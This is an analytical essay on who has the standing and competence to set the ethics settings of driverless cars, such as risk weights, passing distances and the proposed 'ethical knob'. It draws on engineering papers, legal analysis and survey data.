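# Who Is Qualified to Set the Moral Preferences of Driverless Cars?

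## What can be set in a driverless car, and what would qualify someone to set it

A driverless car does all the driving in its approved conditions, and nobody in it has to watch the road or take over. Engineers usually classify driving automation from level 0 to level 5, using the *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from SAE International, a professional body of vehicle engineers. Driverless cars are levels 4 and 5. A level 4 car drives itself within limits, such as one part of a city, and a level 5 car would drive itself everywhere. Level 2 is driver assistance, in which the system steers and controls speed while a human driver keeps watching and stays responsible. That driver must be ready to take control with or without warning, according to *Levels of Automation*, an industry guide from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation. Under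 the summary chart from SAE (2021), anyone using such features is driving, even with both feet off the pedals. At level 3, the system drives, but a person must take over when it signals.

Driverless taxis already carry the public in American cities. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had opened its service in 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). A month later it was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Its paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 a week in 2026 (UA.News, *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*).

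A driverless car's software has to divide risk between the passenger and the people outside on every ride. An ethics setting is any adjustable value or rule that determines how the car trades off one person's safety or interests against another's.

### Where a preference enters the software

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents a planner with open code, which makes it a convenient example. At each time step, the program generates many possible paths and estimates the risk each one poses to every road user nearby. Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, from 0 (nobody hurt) to 1 (the worst possible injury). Harm depends on mass, speed, angle and area of impact, with one formula for people inside vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately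 left out age and gender. The program then sorts the paths into classes, partly by whether they exceed a limit called the maximum acceptable risk, and chooses the path with the lowest cost function value in the best available class.

That cost normally adds up risk, lost time and discomfort. The risk part is itself a weighted sum:

risk cost = *B* × (average risk) + *E* × (average difference in risk between road users) + *M* × (worst possible harm to anyone) − *B* × (discount for road users responsible for the danger)

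Weight *B* favours minimising overall risk, *E* favours spreading risk evenly, and *M* favours protecting the person who could suffer the worst injury, however unlikely that injury is. If *E* is raised, the car will accept slightly more total risk to keep one person from carrying most of it. The discount reduces the weight given to someone who, for example, breaks a traffic rule, but never to zero.

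These numbers and the maximum acceptable risk are all ethics settings, and engineering alone does not determine their values. Geisslinger and colleagues left them open because they thought a consensus among all road users should decide them, and used equal weights only as an example for testing. In 2,000 simulated scenarios, they compared equal weights with a selfish version that counted only the risk to the car itself. With equal weights, the highest risks to other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, were much lower, while the car's own risk stayed about the same. The two versions differed less clearly in the harm done in simulated crashes, which the team attributed partly to the small number of crashes.

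Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that this planner estimates every risk from the car's own point of view. A motorist who has the car in his blind spot faces a different risk from the car, which can see him. They ran 683 scenarios with a car that minimised its own risk, the risk as others would estimate it, or the average of both. Compared with minimising only its own risk, minimising the average increased the car's risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and cut the risk to every other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. In both studies the simulated traffic did not react to the car, so those percentages are unlikely to hold on a real street. The simulations do show that changing the setting moves risk from some people to others.

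Some systems learn to drive by trial and error, and their designers build the weights into the training. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) describes a "selfish" mode and an "ethical" mode, which uses the same three factors of total risk, equality and worst case. The designers would have to retrain such a system to change a weight, unless they had built in a way to adjust it.

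### Crash settings and driving-style settings

A crash setting is an ethics setting that applies only when some harm has become unavoidable. A driving-style setting governs speed, following distance and the room left when passing in everyday driving. Writers on the subject do not always mean the same one. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, notes a dispute over whether the dilemmas that matter are those where the car must harm somebody or those of normal driving. Poszler (2024), in *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems*, holds that companies need to program in advance both how much distance the car keeps and whom it hits if a crash is inevitable. The same code can cover both kinds of setting. The planner of Geisslinger and colleagues uses the same risk weights throughout, and only stops counting comfort and travel time when no acceptable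 path is left.

Crash settings have had most of the attention because they resemble the trolley problem, the philosophers' puzzle about steering a runaway tram towards one person to save five, but they may deserve less. Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, argues that braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving, given what a car can know in the moment and how tyres behave. A tyre has limited grip, and swerving uses some of the grip needed for braking. If she is right, there is almost nothing left for a crash setting to determine. Bracanović, in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, reaches a similar conclusion on moral grounds, arguing that cars should have no rule for choosing one human life over another.

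Neither argument eliminates driving-style settings. A car with no crash setting still has to pass a cyclist at some distance, and Krügel and Uhl (2024) point out in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* that a simple rule such as hitting the brakes does not remove the question of how much distance to leave.

### Passing a cyclist

Suppose a driverless car with one passenger comes up behind a cyclist on a two-lane road while another car, with only its driver inside, approaches from the front. Excluding the driverless car's own width, there are 2.5 metres to divide between the cyclist's side and the oncoming car's side. Moving half a metre away from the cyclist puts the driverless car half a metre closer to the oncoming car.

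The rates below are invented to show the arithmetic. The calculation assumes a harm of 0.8 to a cyclist the car strikes and 0.3 to each of the two motorists if the cars scrape each other. Expected harm is given per million passes.

| Room for cyclist | Room for oncoming car | Collisions with cyclist, per million | Collisions with oncoming car, per million | Expected harm to cyclist | Expected harm to each motorist | Total |
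|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 1.5 m | 4 | 0.5 | 3.2 | 0.15 | 3.5 |
| 1.5 m | 1.0 m | 2 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| 2.0 m | 0.5 m | 1 | 3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 2.6 |

A car set to protect its passenger passes the cyclist at 1.0 metre. If it is set to minimise total harm, it passes at 1.5 metres, and if it is set to spread risk evenly, it passes at 2.0 metres, where the cyclist and motorists face nearly the same risk. A limit on the expected harm to any one person can overrule all these settings. If the limit is 0.5 per million, no passing distance meets it, and the car stays behind the cyclist until the road clears. Geisslinger and colleagues illustrate their maximum acceptable risk with much the same scene. Waiting costs the passenger time, so setting the limit also means weighing one person's interests against another's.

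In a German study, reported in a preprint, Krügel and Uhl (2022) had participants use a screen to slide a self-driving car sideways, in 99 steps, between two other road users. The middle position gave the lowest chance of any collision. On average, participants accepted a higher chance of collision to move the car away from whichever vehicle held more passengers, even when they had to imagine riding in the self-driving car themselves. They gave a cyclist slightly more room than a lone motorist, though the difference was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Participants were told that every collision would kill everyone involved, so the cyclist's greater frailty should not explain the extra room.

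For one passenger on one trip, the choice between 1.0 and 1.5 metres hardly matters, because the closer distance adds only two collisions per million passes. But a fleet that provides half a million rides a week provides 26 million a year. If each ride included one such pass, the invented rates would produce 104 collisions with cyclists a year at 1.0 metre and 52 at 1.5. Himmelreich (2020), in *Ethics of Technology needs more Political Philosophy*, makes the same point about left turns across oncoming traffic. The risk of any single turn is negligible, but a large fleet that makes them all day should expect a significant number of injuries. Driving round the block instead is safer but takes more of everybody's time. A value in fleet software therefore works more like a traffic regulation than like a human driver's habits, which affect only the people that driver happens to meet.

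### Standing and competence

Someone has to pick the row in the table, and the candidates are the passenger, the car's owner, the manufacturer, a panel of experts, the public (by survey or vote) and the legislature. Tolksdorf and colleagues observe that, for now, the choice is mainly the designer's. This was also the case early on. For example, the cycling site road.cc reported that Google's self-driving car gave cyclists extra space when it detected them in the lane.

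Himmelreich complains that the debate tends to ask which of these candidates would choose best and forgets to ask who has the authority to choose at all. Even if we all agreed that eating meat is wrong, he argues, we might still deny that a private company may regulate it. A person can have standing, which is the right to make a decision, without competence, which is the ability to make it well. In *Designing Driving Automation for Human Autonomy*, Santoni de Sio and Fossa (2023) worry about designers, manufacturers or policymakers making personal decisions for users despite having "no right nor particular competence to do so".

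People can claim a right to choose a car's settings on different grounds. Passengers' own bodies are at risk, and Himmelreich suggests letting them set at least some of the driving parameters. But cyclists and oncoming drivers are also at risk, and they have no say in the passenger's choice. Santoni de Sio and Fossa think this favours having a parliament or government body that represents everyone choose the crash settings. Owning the car seems a weaker basis for deciding about other people's safety, and the owner of a robotaxi may be a company. A manufacturer can argue that it built the car and is accountable for it. Expertise alone does not give experts a right to decide, so they would need someone else to authorize them.

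Competence should also be divided, into moral understanding and driving competence. Moral understanding is the ability to see which considerations matter in a choice, weigh them and give reasons for the result. Driving competence is the ability to control a car, spot hazards and judge risk in traffic, which a driving test tries to measure. A person can easily have one without the other, and a person with standing may have neither.

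Someone whose only qualification is standing might choose 2.0 metres because more room for the cyclist sounds safer, and never think about the oncoming car. Or he might choose 1.0 to protect himself, without considering that he would have to justify it to the cyclist. Such mistakes are plausible, since only 1,807 of the 4,104 people who began the survey by Krügel and Uhl answered both questions checking that they understood the traffic situation. Some of the others were no doubt clicking through, but a public vote on settings would include them. Waymo also carries passengers as young as 13 on accounts linked to a parent's, a service UA.News expected to cover eight cities. These passengers may be too young to drive or vote.

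A philosopher who had never driven could explain why the cyclist, who is the most exposed and poses the least danger to others, has a strong claim to protection. But she would have little idea how fast the risk of a head-on collision rises as the gap to oncoming traffic narrows. Good intentions would not make up for this. In simulations by Tolksdorf and colleagues, the car that considered only other people's risk produced the highest total risk, because it took on so much itself. She might also set the maximum acceptable risk so low that the car never passes anyone. Roboticists call the extreme case the freezing robot problem, in which a machine that must avoid all risk cannot move.

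An excellent driver, by contrast, could correct every collision rate in the table from experience and would know when to hang back. But he could not work out from the rates whether to minimise the total or even out the shares, and driving skill would not help him decide. He would probably fall back on his own driving habits, which every car in the fleet would then share. Drivers' habits are a doubtful guide. Himmelreich cites research suggesting that a driver's readiness to yield at a crosswalk can vary with the pedestrian's age, race and gender.

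A licence can certify competence if the test behind it is good, but it cannot by itself confer standing. A surgeon's certificate is evidence that she can take out an appendix, and it gives her no right to operate on a patient who refuses. A driving licence does carry a permission, but only to drive a car, and that permission comes from the law that attaches it to the test. If a parliament ruled that only licensed drivers, or only people with some certificate in ethics, could choose a car's settings, their standing would come from parliament, and the test would only identify who qualified. Voters have standing without taking any exam.

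Formosa (2022), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Ethical Settings*, sorts the main options by whether the user controls the setting. Each owner or passenger chooses a personal ethics setting, for example with the proposed "ethical knob", which would let them weigh their own safety against other people's. Such a setting need not be selfish, although Bracanović assumes that most would be in practice. A mandatory ethics setting is a single setting that every car must have and no user can change. Its supporters think it would make everyone safer. The definition doesn't specify whether a legislature, a regulator or a panel of experts would choose the setting.

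## The ethical knob: letting the passenger choose

The ethical knob is a dial that the passenger uses to choose the car's crash setting. Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, give the passenger the "task (and burden)" of deciding whose life the car should favour when somebody is going to die. The manufacturer supplies the options and makes sure the car follows the passenger's choice.

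The simplest version of the knob has three settings. In altruistic mode, the car always sacrifices its passengers to save people outside it, and in egoistic mode it always does the reverse. Egoistic mode could also cover the passenger's family. In impartial mode, every life counts the same, so the car does whatever kills the fewest people and breaks ties by a default rule or at random. Passengers could change the setting whenever they liked, so a mother might choose one setting when she is alone and another when her child is in the back.

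Contissa and colleagues wanted to avoid two alternatives. If the law required every car to be impartial, many people might refuse to ride in one, and the roads would lose whatever safety driverless cars bring. Manufacturers, if left to choose, would compete for customers by protecting the passenger at the pedestrian's expense. The knob does not obviously solve the second problem, because a customer who would have bought a selfish car can turn it to egoistic. The main argument for a single mandatory setting is that selfish settings could harm everyone. The knob would still change who is legally responsible for the deaths.

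### Who is liable for the deaths

Contissa and colleagues consider three crashes, comparing a human driver, a programmer and a passenger with an ethical knob. In each crash, staying on course kills whoever is ahead, and the human driver has done nothing to create the danger.

| Crash | Human driver stays on course | Programmer makes the car stay on course | Passenger has a knob |
|---|---|---|---|
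| Several pedestrians ahead; swerving kills one passer-by | The law can justify it, because it condemns killing more than letting die | Doubtful, because the programmer deliberately chose more deaths | The setting makes no difference, and the car swerves |
| One pedestrian ahead; swerving kills the passenger | Necessity justifies it | Lawyers dispute it | The setting decides, and necessity may excuse an egoistic choice |
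| Several pedestrians ahead; swerving kills the passenger | Necessity justifies it | No legal system could justify it | The car stays on course only in egoistic mode, and necessity may excuse that choice |

Necessity is a defence for someone who breaks the law to escape a serious danger. Legal systems define it differently, but Contissa and colleagues find that they commonly require a present danger that the person did not voluntarily cause and cannot otherwise avoid. The act must also be proportionate to the danger. They think a driver can meet these conditions even if he kills several pedestrians to save himself. A programmer is not personally in danger, and it is controversial whether the defence covers killing one stranger to save another.

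The knob matters most in the third crash, where the car drives into several people to save its one passenger. A programmer who chose this would have no defence, while a passenger who chose it might escape punishment because his own life was at stake, although he could still have to pay compensation. The manufacturer would owe no more than the maker of an ordinary car, unless its knob offered an illegal setting.

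The passenger's defence seems weaker than this suggests, because someone who sets a dial in his driveway is not in present danger. Contissa and colleagues rely on his having anticipated the danger when he set the dial, but in the first crash they count that advance choice against him. They say he cannot plead there, as a human driver can, that he merely failed to swerve, because he chose beforehand. It is hard to see why choosing beforehand should defeat that excuse but not the one based on danger.

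Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, points out in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars* (2016) that a driver who panics and swerves the wrong way is unlikely to be prosecuted, because he had no time to think. A programmer may have had a year or more. Lin argues that the death could count as premeditated homicide if she meant the car to behave as it did, or as gross negligence if she never realised that it might. The same argument applies to a passenger who sets a dial at leisure. He could face either charge, depending on how well he understood the dial.

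### The knob as an exchange rate

The three modes assume that the car knows who will die. A real car would have only probabilities, so Contissa and colleagues also describe a knob that turns smoothly from 0 to 1. Its position, *x*, is the weight of the passenger's life, and 1 − *x* is the weight of a third party's life, meaning that of anyone outside the car. Suppose that swerving would kill the passenger with probability *p*, and that going straight would kill a pedestrian with probability *q*. The car multiplies each probability by the weight of the life at risk and takes the option with the smaller product. It therefore swerves when

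*x* × *p* < (1 − *x*) × *q*

In their example, the knob is at 0.6, the passenger's risk from swerving is 0.5 and the pedestrian's risk from going straight is 0.9. Swerving scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and going straight scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's risk is 0.7, going straight scores 0.28 and the car goes straight. With the knob at 0.5, the car would swerve in both cases, because the pedestrian's risk is higher than the passenger's.

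Rearranging the inequality shows how the knob trades off the two risks. The car swerves when the passenger's risk is less than (1 − *x*)/*x* times the pedestrian's. The inverse, *x*/(1 − *x*), is the number of strangers' lives that the car weighs the same as one passenger's.

| Knob position | Strangers' lives worth one passenger's | Risk of death the car will impose on its passenger to avoid certainly killing a pedestrian |
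|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | anything short of certain death |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | up to 67% |
| 0.75 | 3 | up to 33% |
| 0.9 | 9 | up to 11% |
| 0.95 | 19 | up to 5% |
| 0.99 | 99 | up to 1% |

Contissa and colleagues imagine a passenger who has set the knob to 0.95. His car will certainly kill a pedestrian if it goes straight, while swerving carries a 10 per cent risk of killing the passenger. His setting allows a risk of only about 5 per cent, so the car goes straight. If he valued his own life at 99 times a stranger's, even a 2 per cent risk would make the car kill the pedestrian, although swerving would probably have killed nobody.

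The dial is also very uneven. Turning it from 0.5 to 0.75 raises the exchange rate from 1 to 3, while the much smaller turn from 0.95 to 0.99 raises it from 19 to 99. At either end, the car always protects one side, which, when outcomes are uncertain, means protecting it from even the smallest risk, whatever happens to the other. At 1, a pedestrian's life has no weight, so the car will kill him to spare its passenger a one-in-a-million risk, and at 0 it will drive its passenger to certain death to spare a pedestrian the same risk.

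The number of people matters too. With the knob at 0.6 and the first set of probabilities, the car swerved, putting one passenger at risk to protect one pedestrian. Contissa and colleagues then kept the knob at 0.6 but put four passengers in the car and two people in the road. Swerving now scores 4 × 0.30 = 1.2 and going straight scores 2 × 0.36 = 0.72, so the car goes straight, the lower-scoring option.

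The ethical knob was meant for crashes, but the same formula could run a driving-style setting. With the invented figures for passing a cyclist, the formula would weigh expected harm instead of the chance of death. The passenger's expected harm would get weight *x*, and the harm to the cyclist and the oncoming driver would get 1 − *x*. With the knob between 0.25 and about 0.91, the car leaves the cyclist 1.5 metres. Above that, it leaves 1.0 metre, and collisions with cyclists double from 2 to 4 per million passes. A passenger who turned the knob from 0.3 to 0.9 would see no change and might conclude that it did very little. A real car could choose among many more distances and would adjust in smaller steps, but the passenger would still have trouble telling how his setting affected cyclists.

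### What the passenger would have to understand

Setting the knob for a crash takes little driving competence, since the car estimates the probabilities and the passenger supplies only the weight. He needs enough moral understanding to decide whether his own life should count more than a stranger's, and by how much, and to give a reason the stranger could take seriously. He also needs to know which setting matches his decision. A man might hold the common view that his life counts somewhat more than a stranger's, and choose 0.8 because that looks like "somewhat more" on a dial that stops at 1. His car would then give his life the same weight as the lives of four strangers, and would kill a pedestrian for certain to spare him a 26 per cent risk of death.

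An untested passenger probably would not know this. Many people did not get past the simpler comprehension questions in Krügel and Uhl's survey, and passengers setting a dial before a trip may be no more attentive. Small probabilities make the choice harder still. When going straight would certainly kill a pedestrian, settings of 0.95 and 0.99 lead to different decisions only if the passenger's risk is between about 1 and 5 per cent. A passenger who thinks of both 1 and 5 per cent as "hardly any risk" cannot tell the two settings apart.

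A passenger who selects impartial mode has not specified which impartial rule the car should follow, and different rules that treat everyone alike can lead to different decisions. Contissa and colleagues describe a car that can go straight, with a 0.9 chance of killing one pedestrian, or swerve, with a 0.6 chance of killing each of three passers-by. Minimising expected deaths means going straight, since 0.9 is less than 1.8. Another rule, which the philosopher Derek Leben derived from John Rawls's theory of justice, protects whoever would be worst off. Under that rule the car swerves, because no passer-by faces a risk as high as 0.9.

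Contissa and colleagues prefer to minimise deaths. Someone who did not know which of the four people she would be, they argue, would have a 0.225 chance of dying if the car went straight and a 0.45 chance (which they round up to 0.5) if it swerved. They are less sure about injuries. If going straight would certainly paralyse one person's legs and swerving would certainly cost three people one leg each, they think equality gives a case for swerving, though a very debatable one. The manufacturer of a three-position knob has therefore already settled a disputed moral question before the passenger chooses a setting.

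A better display might help. *Ethics2vec* (2025) notes that users of a black-box machine typically know nothing about its ethical values, and proposes a way to map the machine's behaviour onto values they recognise, so that they can compare strategies and judge which trade-offs they accept. For a knob, the carmaker could do something much simpler and show the passenger what the car would do in a few crashes. The carmaker could even have the passenger predict the car's choice before the setting is accepted, to test whether he understands it.

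### Whose proxy is the car?

The knob's supporters have reasons for giving passengers the choice that do not depend on passengers choosing well. Millar (2015), in *Technology as Moral Proxy*, draws his argument from medicine, where a proxy who decides for a patient who cannot act for herself should follow her wishes. He thinks a device can be a proxy too. His example is Jane, a patient facing end-of-life decisions, who has an implanted defibrillator that can shock her heart back into rhythm. She should decide whether it stays on, but she cannot turn it off directly, so the device may be carrying out someone else's decision about her death.

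He then imagines a man called Steve in a self-driving car on a single-lane mountain road. A child runs out and trips at the mouth of a tunnel, and the car can either hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill Steve. Millar argues that the car acts as a proxy for whoever set its response. If Google's engineers programmed it always to protect Steve when he is not legally at fault, it is Google's proxy, even if Steve believes he ought to risk his life for a child. Millar considers this paternalistic even if Google happens to choose what Steve would have chosen. He thinks Steve should decide because Steve, unlike the manufacturer, has his life directly at risk.

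But the child's life is directly at risk as well. Jane's switch affects Jane, while Steve's setting determines whether the car protects him or somebody else, so the comparison with a patient's consent leaves out the other person. Millar has a good argument against leaving the choice to the manufacturer, but he has not shown that Steve has more standing than the child, or than people who might speak for the child.

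Consent in medicine must also be informed, and Millar accepts this condition for devices. He wants designers to make users activate morally important modes explicitly rather than rely on a default, and he says users will need education about which features have moral consequences. He would oppose requiring a test, at least in medicine, because he distrusts gatekeepers who control a patient's access to the settings of her own device. They may wrongly assume that she is prone to accidents or hasty judgments. He thinks designers should guard against accidental harm, but he treats whether they should guard against a competent person's deliberate choice as a separate question.

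This seems right for Jane's defibrillator. But a passenger who misreads the knob may kill someone who never agreed to the risk, and protecting such people is the usual reason for requiring drivers to pass a test.

Many people would still like to choose. The Conversation's 2014 article *Self-driving cars need 'adjustable ethics' set by owners* cites a survey in which 44 per cent of respondents thought they should be able to choose how their car behaves in an emergency. About 33 per cent preferred lawmakers to decide, and only 12 per cent preferred the car maker. The article doesn't give the sample's size or make-up, and wanting to choose isn't evidence that someone is competent to do so.

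### Can a passenger be responsible for a setting he did not understand?

*Customizable Ethics Settings for Building Resilience and Narrowing the Responsibility Gap* (Soltanzadeh, Galliott and Jevglevskaja, 2020) defends user choice partly on grounds of autonomy, which it defines as authority over decisions of practical importance to one's own life. An adjustable setting respects that authority whatever the user chooses. Several of the paper's examples are everyday choices, such as whether a car takes the route with the lowest emissions, stops to let an animal cross or slows down so that another driver can merge. Passengers have a strong claim to make such choices because other people usually have little to lose from them, but the claim is weaker when a setting can kill someone else.

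Their second reason is the responsibility gap. A gap exists only if a morally significant result follows from something people could have controlled, yet nobody can fairly be held responsible for it. Soltanzadeh and colleagues imagine a society where thunderstorms are so rare, and lightning rods so expensive, that everyone agrees not to require them. Then lightning kills several people in a building without a rod. A rod would have saved them, but the builder broke no rule, the people who decided against rods had good evidence, and no manufacturer sold a faulty rod.

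Driverless cars could cause deaths of this kind if nobody has to program them with harm in mind. An adjustable setting gives people control over the outcome, and it makes the manufacturer responsible for providing the setting and the user responsible for choosing a position. Soltanzadeh and colleagues say the invention of bicycle helmets likewise made manufacturers responsible for producing safe helmets and riders responsible for wearing them.

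A cyclist, though, needs to know only that she should put the helmet on. No knob setting is right for everybody, so a passenger has to understand what the settings do before she can sensibly prefer one. Soltanzadeh and colleagues base responsibility on the principle that we can judge people only for what depends on factors under their control. A passenger who chooses 0.95, believing that he has asked for a slight preference, controls the setting but does not know that he is valuing himself at nineteen strangers. It would be odd to blame him as though he had decided to do so. Because of cases like this, philosophers commonly require knowledge as well as control.

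Ignorance does not always excuse people. If a motorist drives through a stop sign because she never learned what it means, we blame her for not learning. She had a duty to find out, she could have taken lessons, and an examiner should have noticed that she didn't know. A passenger with an ethical knob has had no lessons or exam on how to use it. It would be fair to hold him responsible if he understood the setting or had a reasonable chance to, but the proposal does nothing to ensure either. Without that, there would be someone to sue, but much of the gap in moral responsibility would remain.

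The comparison with soldiers supports the same conclusion. Soltanzadeh and colleagues would also put adjustable ethics settings in autonomous weapons and hold operators or commanders responsible for the "intended effects" of the settings they prefer. Armies normally train people before giving them such authority. And responsibility for intended effects does not obviously cover what a confused passenger never meant to happen.

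*A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) quotes a robotaxi user who foresees personal settings for things like speed and thinks they would make it hard to determine who is responsible after an accident. This user reasons that if the passenger takes no part and something goes wrong, the system is probably responsible. The study also records the worry that a passenger might be to blame merely for having ordered the ride, since the car follows the passenger's instructions. These are a few users' impressions and may not match the law, but they suggest that giving passengers a control would not by itself make clear to them what responsibility they had taken on.

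Neither Contissa and colleagues nor Soltanzadeh and colleagues require the user to pass a test. Later technical work does not provide one either. Geisslinger and colleagues, whose planner has several risk weights instead of one knob, note that individuals may want different ethical emphases and call user choice an important requirement. They suggest studies of which values each user prefers as a next step. Such studies would record what people choose, but someone would still have to check whether they understood their choices. *Ethics2vec* offers users a translation but leaves them to judge whether they have understood it.

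### A legal limit on selfishness

Lin objected to adjustable ethics before Contissa and colleagues published their proposal. *Here's a terrible idea* (Lin, 2014) argues that a setting "merely punts responsibility from manufacturer to customer" and makes no progress towards meeting that responsibility. An injury that results from the customer's setting may even be premeditated if the customer foresaw it. The Conversation's article favours adjustable ethics but concedes much of this, noting that if the car maker succeeds in deflecting liability, the user becomes solely responsible, whether or not he has a well-considered code of ethics.

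Moving responsibility can be worthwhile if it goes to someone better placed to carry it. The passenger is better placed than the manufacturer in one respect, since his own life is at stake, but the manufacturer has engineers, lawyers and crash data, and can test a setting in simulation before anyone rides with it.

Contissa and colleagues would still leave the manufacturer with some liability, citing Lin's view that it should be liable alongside the passenger if its knob allows an illegal choice. Each legal system would then have to decide, through regulation or court rulings, how much selfishness to allow. Soltanzadeh and colleagues would likewise let regulators forbid certain settings, such as any that discriminate by race or gender, and compare this to making people wear seat belts. Regulation looks better suited than court rulings, because a court would normally rule on a setting only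 after somebody had died.

Contissa and colleagues also expect insurers to charge more for selfish settings, or to cover less. The passenger would at least learn from a higher premium that his choice could harm other people, but the increase might be small. Suppose, with invented figures, that a car has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of a crash in which an egoistic setting kills a pedestrian who would otherwise have lived, and that the insurer would then pay $5 million. The extra cost is $50 a year. Many people would readily pay that, and those who could not afford it would be just as entitled to protect themselves.

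A legal limit does not depend on what the passenger can pay, but someone has to choose the number. A maximum of 0.9 would rule out the extreme cases that Contissa and colleagues describe, in which a pedestrian dies to spare the passenger a 10 per cent or even a 2 per cent risk. It would still let a car kill a pedestrian for certain to spare its passenger a 12 per cent risk. A maximum of 0.5 would allow passengers to be impartial or altruistic, but not selfish. Whoever chose the limit would need to understand the exchange rate at least as well as a passenger does, and would be choosing for every car on the road.

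## One setting for every car, chosen by the public or the state

A legal limit on the ethical knob would still leave passengers some choice. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2017 that the state should instead require a single setting in every car, and that this would make passengers safer. Bracanović quotes the rule they propose: "Minimize the harm for all people affected!"

### Selfish settings as a prisoner's dilemma

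In a prisoner's dilemma, each person does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but everyone does worse if all are selfish than if all cooperate. Gogoll and Müller think personal ethics settings would have this structure.

*Autonomous cars* (Pan, 2022), a slide presentation of Pan's paper, compares the two systems using a crash between a car carrying two people and a car carrying one, in which only the people in one car can survive. If both cars must minimise harm, only the person travelling alone dies. If each car protects its own passengers and each is equally likely to succeed, half of these crashes kill one person and half kill two, an average of 1.5 deaths. Someone who doesn't know which seat she will be in has a one in three chance of dying under the mandatory setting and a one in two chance under selfish settings.

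Johanna, the passenger in Gogoll and Müller's example, can choose only her own setting. The table uses invented figures to apply the same crash to her choice. Its assumptions are that each person has a 30 in a million chance of being in such a crash each year, that Johanna is equally likely to have any of the three seats, and that her car follows her setting.

| Johanna's risk of death per year, per million | Everyone else's car minimises harm | Everyone else's car protects its passengers |
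|---|---|---|
| Johanna's car minimises harm | 10 | 20 |
| Johanna's car protects her | 5 | 15 |

Protecting herself lowers Johanna's risk by 5 in a million in either column. Pan points out that this gives her a reason to protect herself even if she believes everyone else has chosen to minimise harm. But the others have the same reason, and if they all act on it, everyone's risk is 15 in a million instead of 10. Gogoll and Müller expect even well-meaning passengers to turn selfish once they realise that others are taking advantage of them. Johanna can't punish a selfish stranger she will never meet again, so Gogoll and Müller want the state to enforce one setting for every car. They think the easiest way to do this is an industry standard that binds manufacturers directly.

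The table depends on Johanna being equally likely to sit in any of the seats. The mandatory setting would double the risk for a commuter who always rides alone, from 15 to 30, because she would die in every one of these crashes instead of the half she would die in if all cars had selfish settings. Gogoll and Müller noticed that their rule might encourage people to share cars, though they thought it highly unlikely that many would pay companions to ride along for protection. A pedestrian, who has no car to protect him, can only gain from a ban on selfish settings. The rule is therefore in everyone's interest only if people judge it before they know how they will travel. That is a reasonable way to think about fairness, but in a real vote solo commuters would already know that they ride alone.

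How selfish people would be is also uncertain. Bracanović cites a poll in which 64 per cent of participants said they would sacrifice a child to save themselves. Krügel and Uhl's German participants accepted some extra risk to benefit other road users. Krügel and Uhl suggest that the conflict may be milder when cars distribute risks instead of certain deaths.

### Would people buy the car?

A mandatory setting can't save anyone if people refuse to use the cars. In 2016 Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan published online surveys of 1,928 Americans. Of the people surveyed, 76 per cent thought it more moral for driverless cars to save pedestrians (Moore, 2016, *Driverless cars should sacrifice passengers*). But many who approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save others were not enthusiastic about riding in one (Scimex, *EXPERT REACTION*). Interest in buying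 a driverless car was two thirds lower if the government enforced such programming than if there was no regulation (Griffith University). Bonnefon and colleagues warned that deaths caused by delayed adoption could outnumber the lives saved by the rule.

These answers fit the prisoner's dilemma, since people approve of a rule for cars in general but don't want it in their own. They also show how a mandatory setting might fail as a remedy, because anyone who dislikes it can keep driving an ordinary car.

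Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022), in *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, tested this with two online surveys. The "utility paradox" is that a setting designed to minimise deaths in crashes could lead to more deaths overall. The researchers asked people to imagine driverless cars that cost the same as ordinary ones and were estimated to reduce accidents by 90 to 94 per cent. For unavoidable crashes, the car could be set to always save its occupants, always save pedestrians, save the greater number or choose at random.

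| Question | UK (186 people, 2021) | Japan (346 people, 2021–22) |
|---|---|---|
| Which program should all cars have? (most popular answer) | Save the most, 55.3% | Save pedestrians, 54.6% |
| Which would you buy? | Save the most 45.7%, occupants 23.4%, pedestrians 23.4% | Save pedestrians 56.9%, the most 24.6%, occupants 15.6% |
| Would buy "save occupants" if a young relative often rode in the car | 57% | 40.2% |
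| Would buy "save pedestrians" if a young relative often walked | 50% | 74.3% |
| Likely to buy a driverless car, with no program specified | 74% | 82% |
| Likely to buy if all cars had to have one program | 47% (save occupants) | 60% (save pedestrians) |

Few people chose to protect the car's occupants until they were asked about a car carrying a young relative. Johanna might well choose an impartial setting for herself but want the car to protect her children first.

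The last two rows are the basis of the case against a mandate. Takaguchi and colleagues conclude that a personal ethics setting would bring the most people into driverless cars, and so save the most lives, at least at first. As a rough calculation, suppose that ordinary cars would kill 1,000 people a year, that driverless cars are 90 per cent safer, and that each person who switches accounts for an equal share of traffic. If 74 per cent of people switched, 334 people would die. If only 47 per cent switched, 577 would die. At that rate, even if the mandatory setting prevented every death involving a driverless car, ordinary cars would still kill 530 people.

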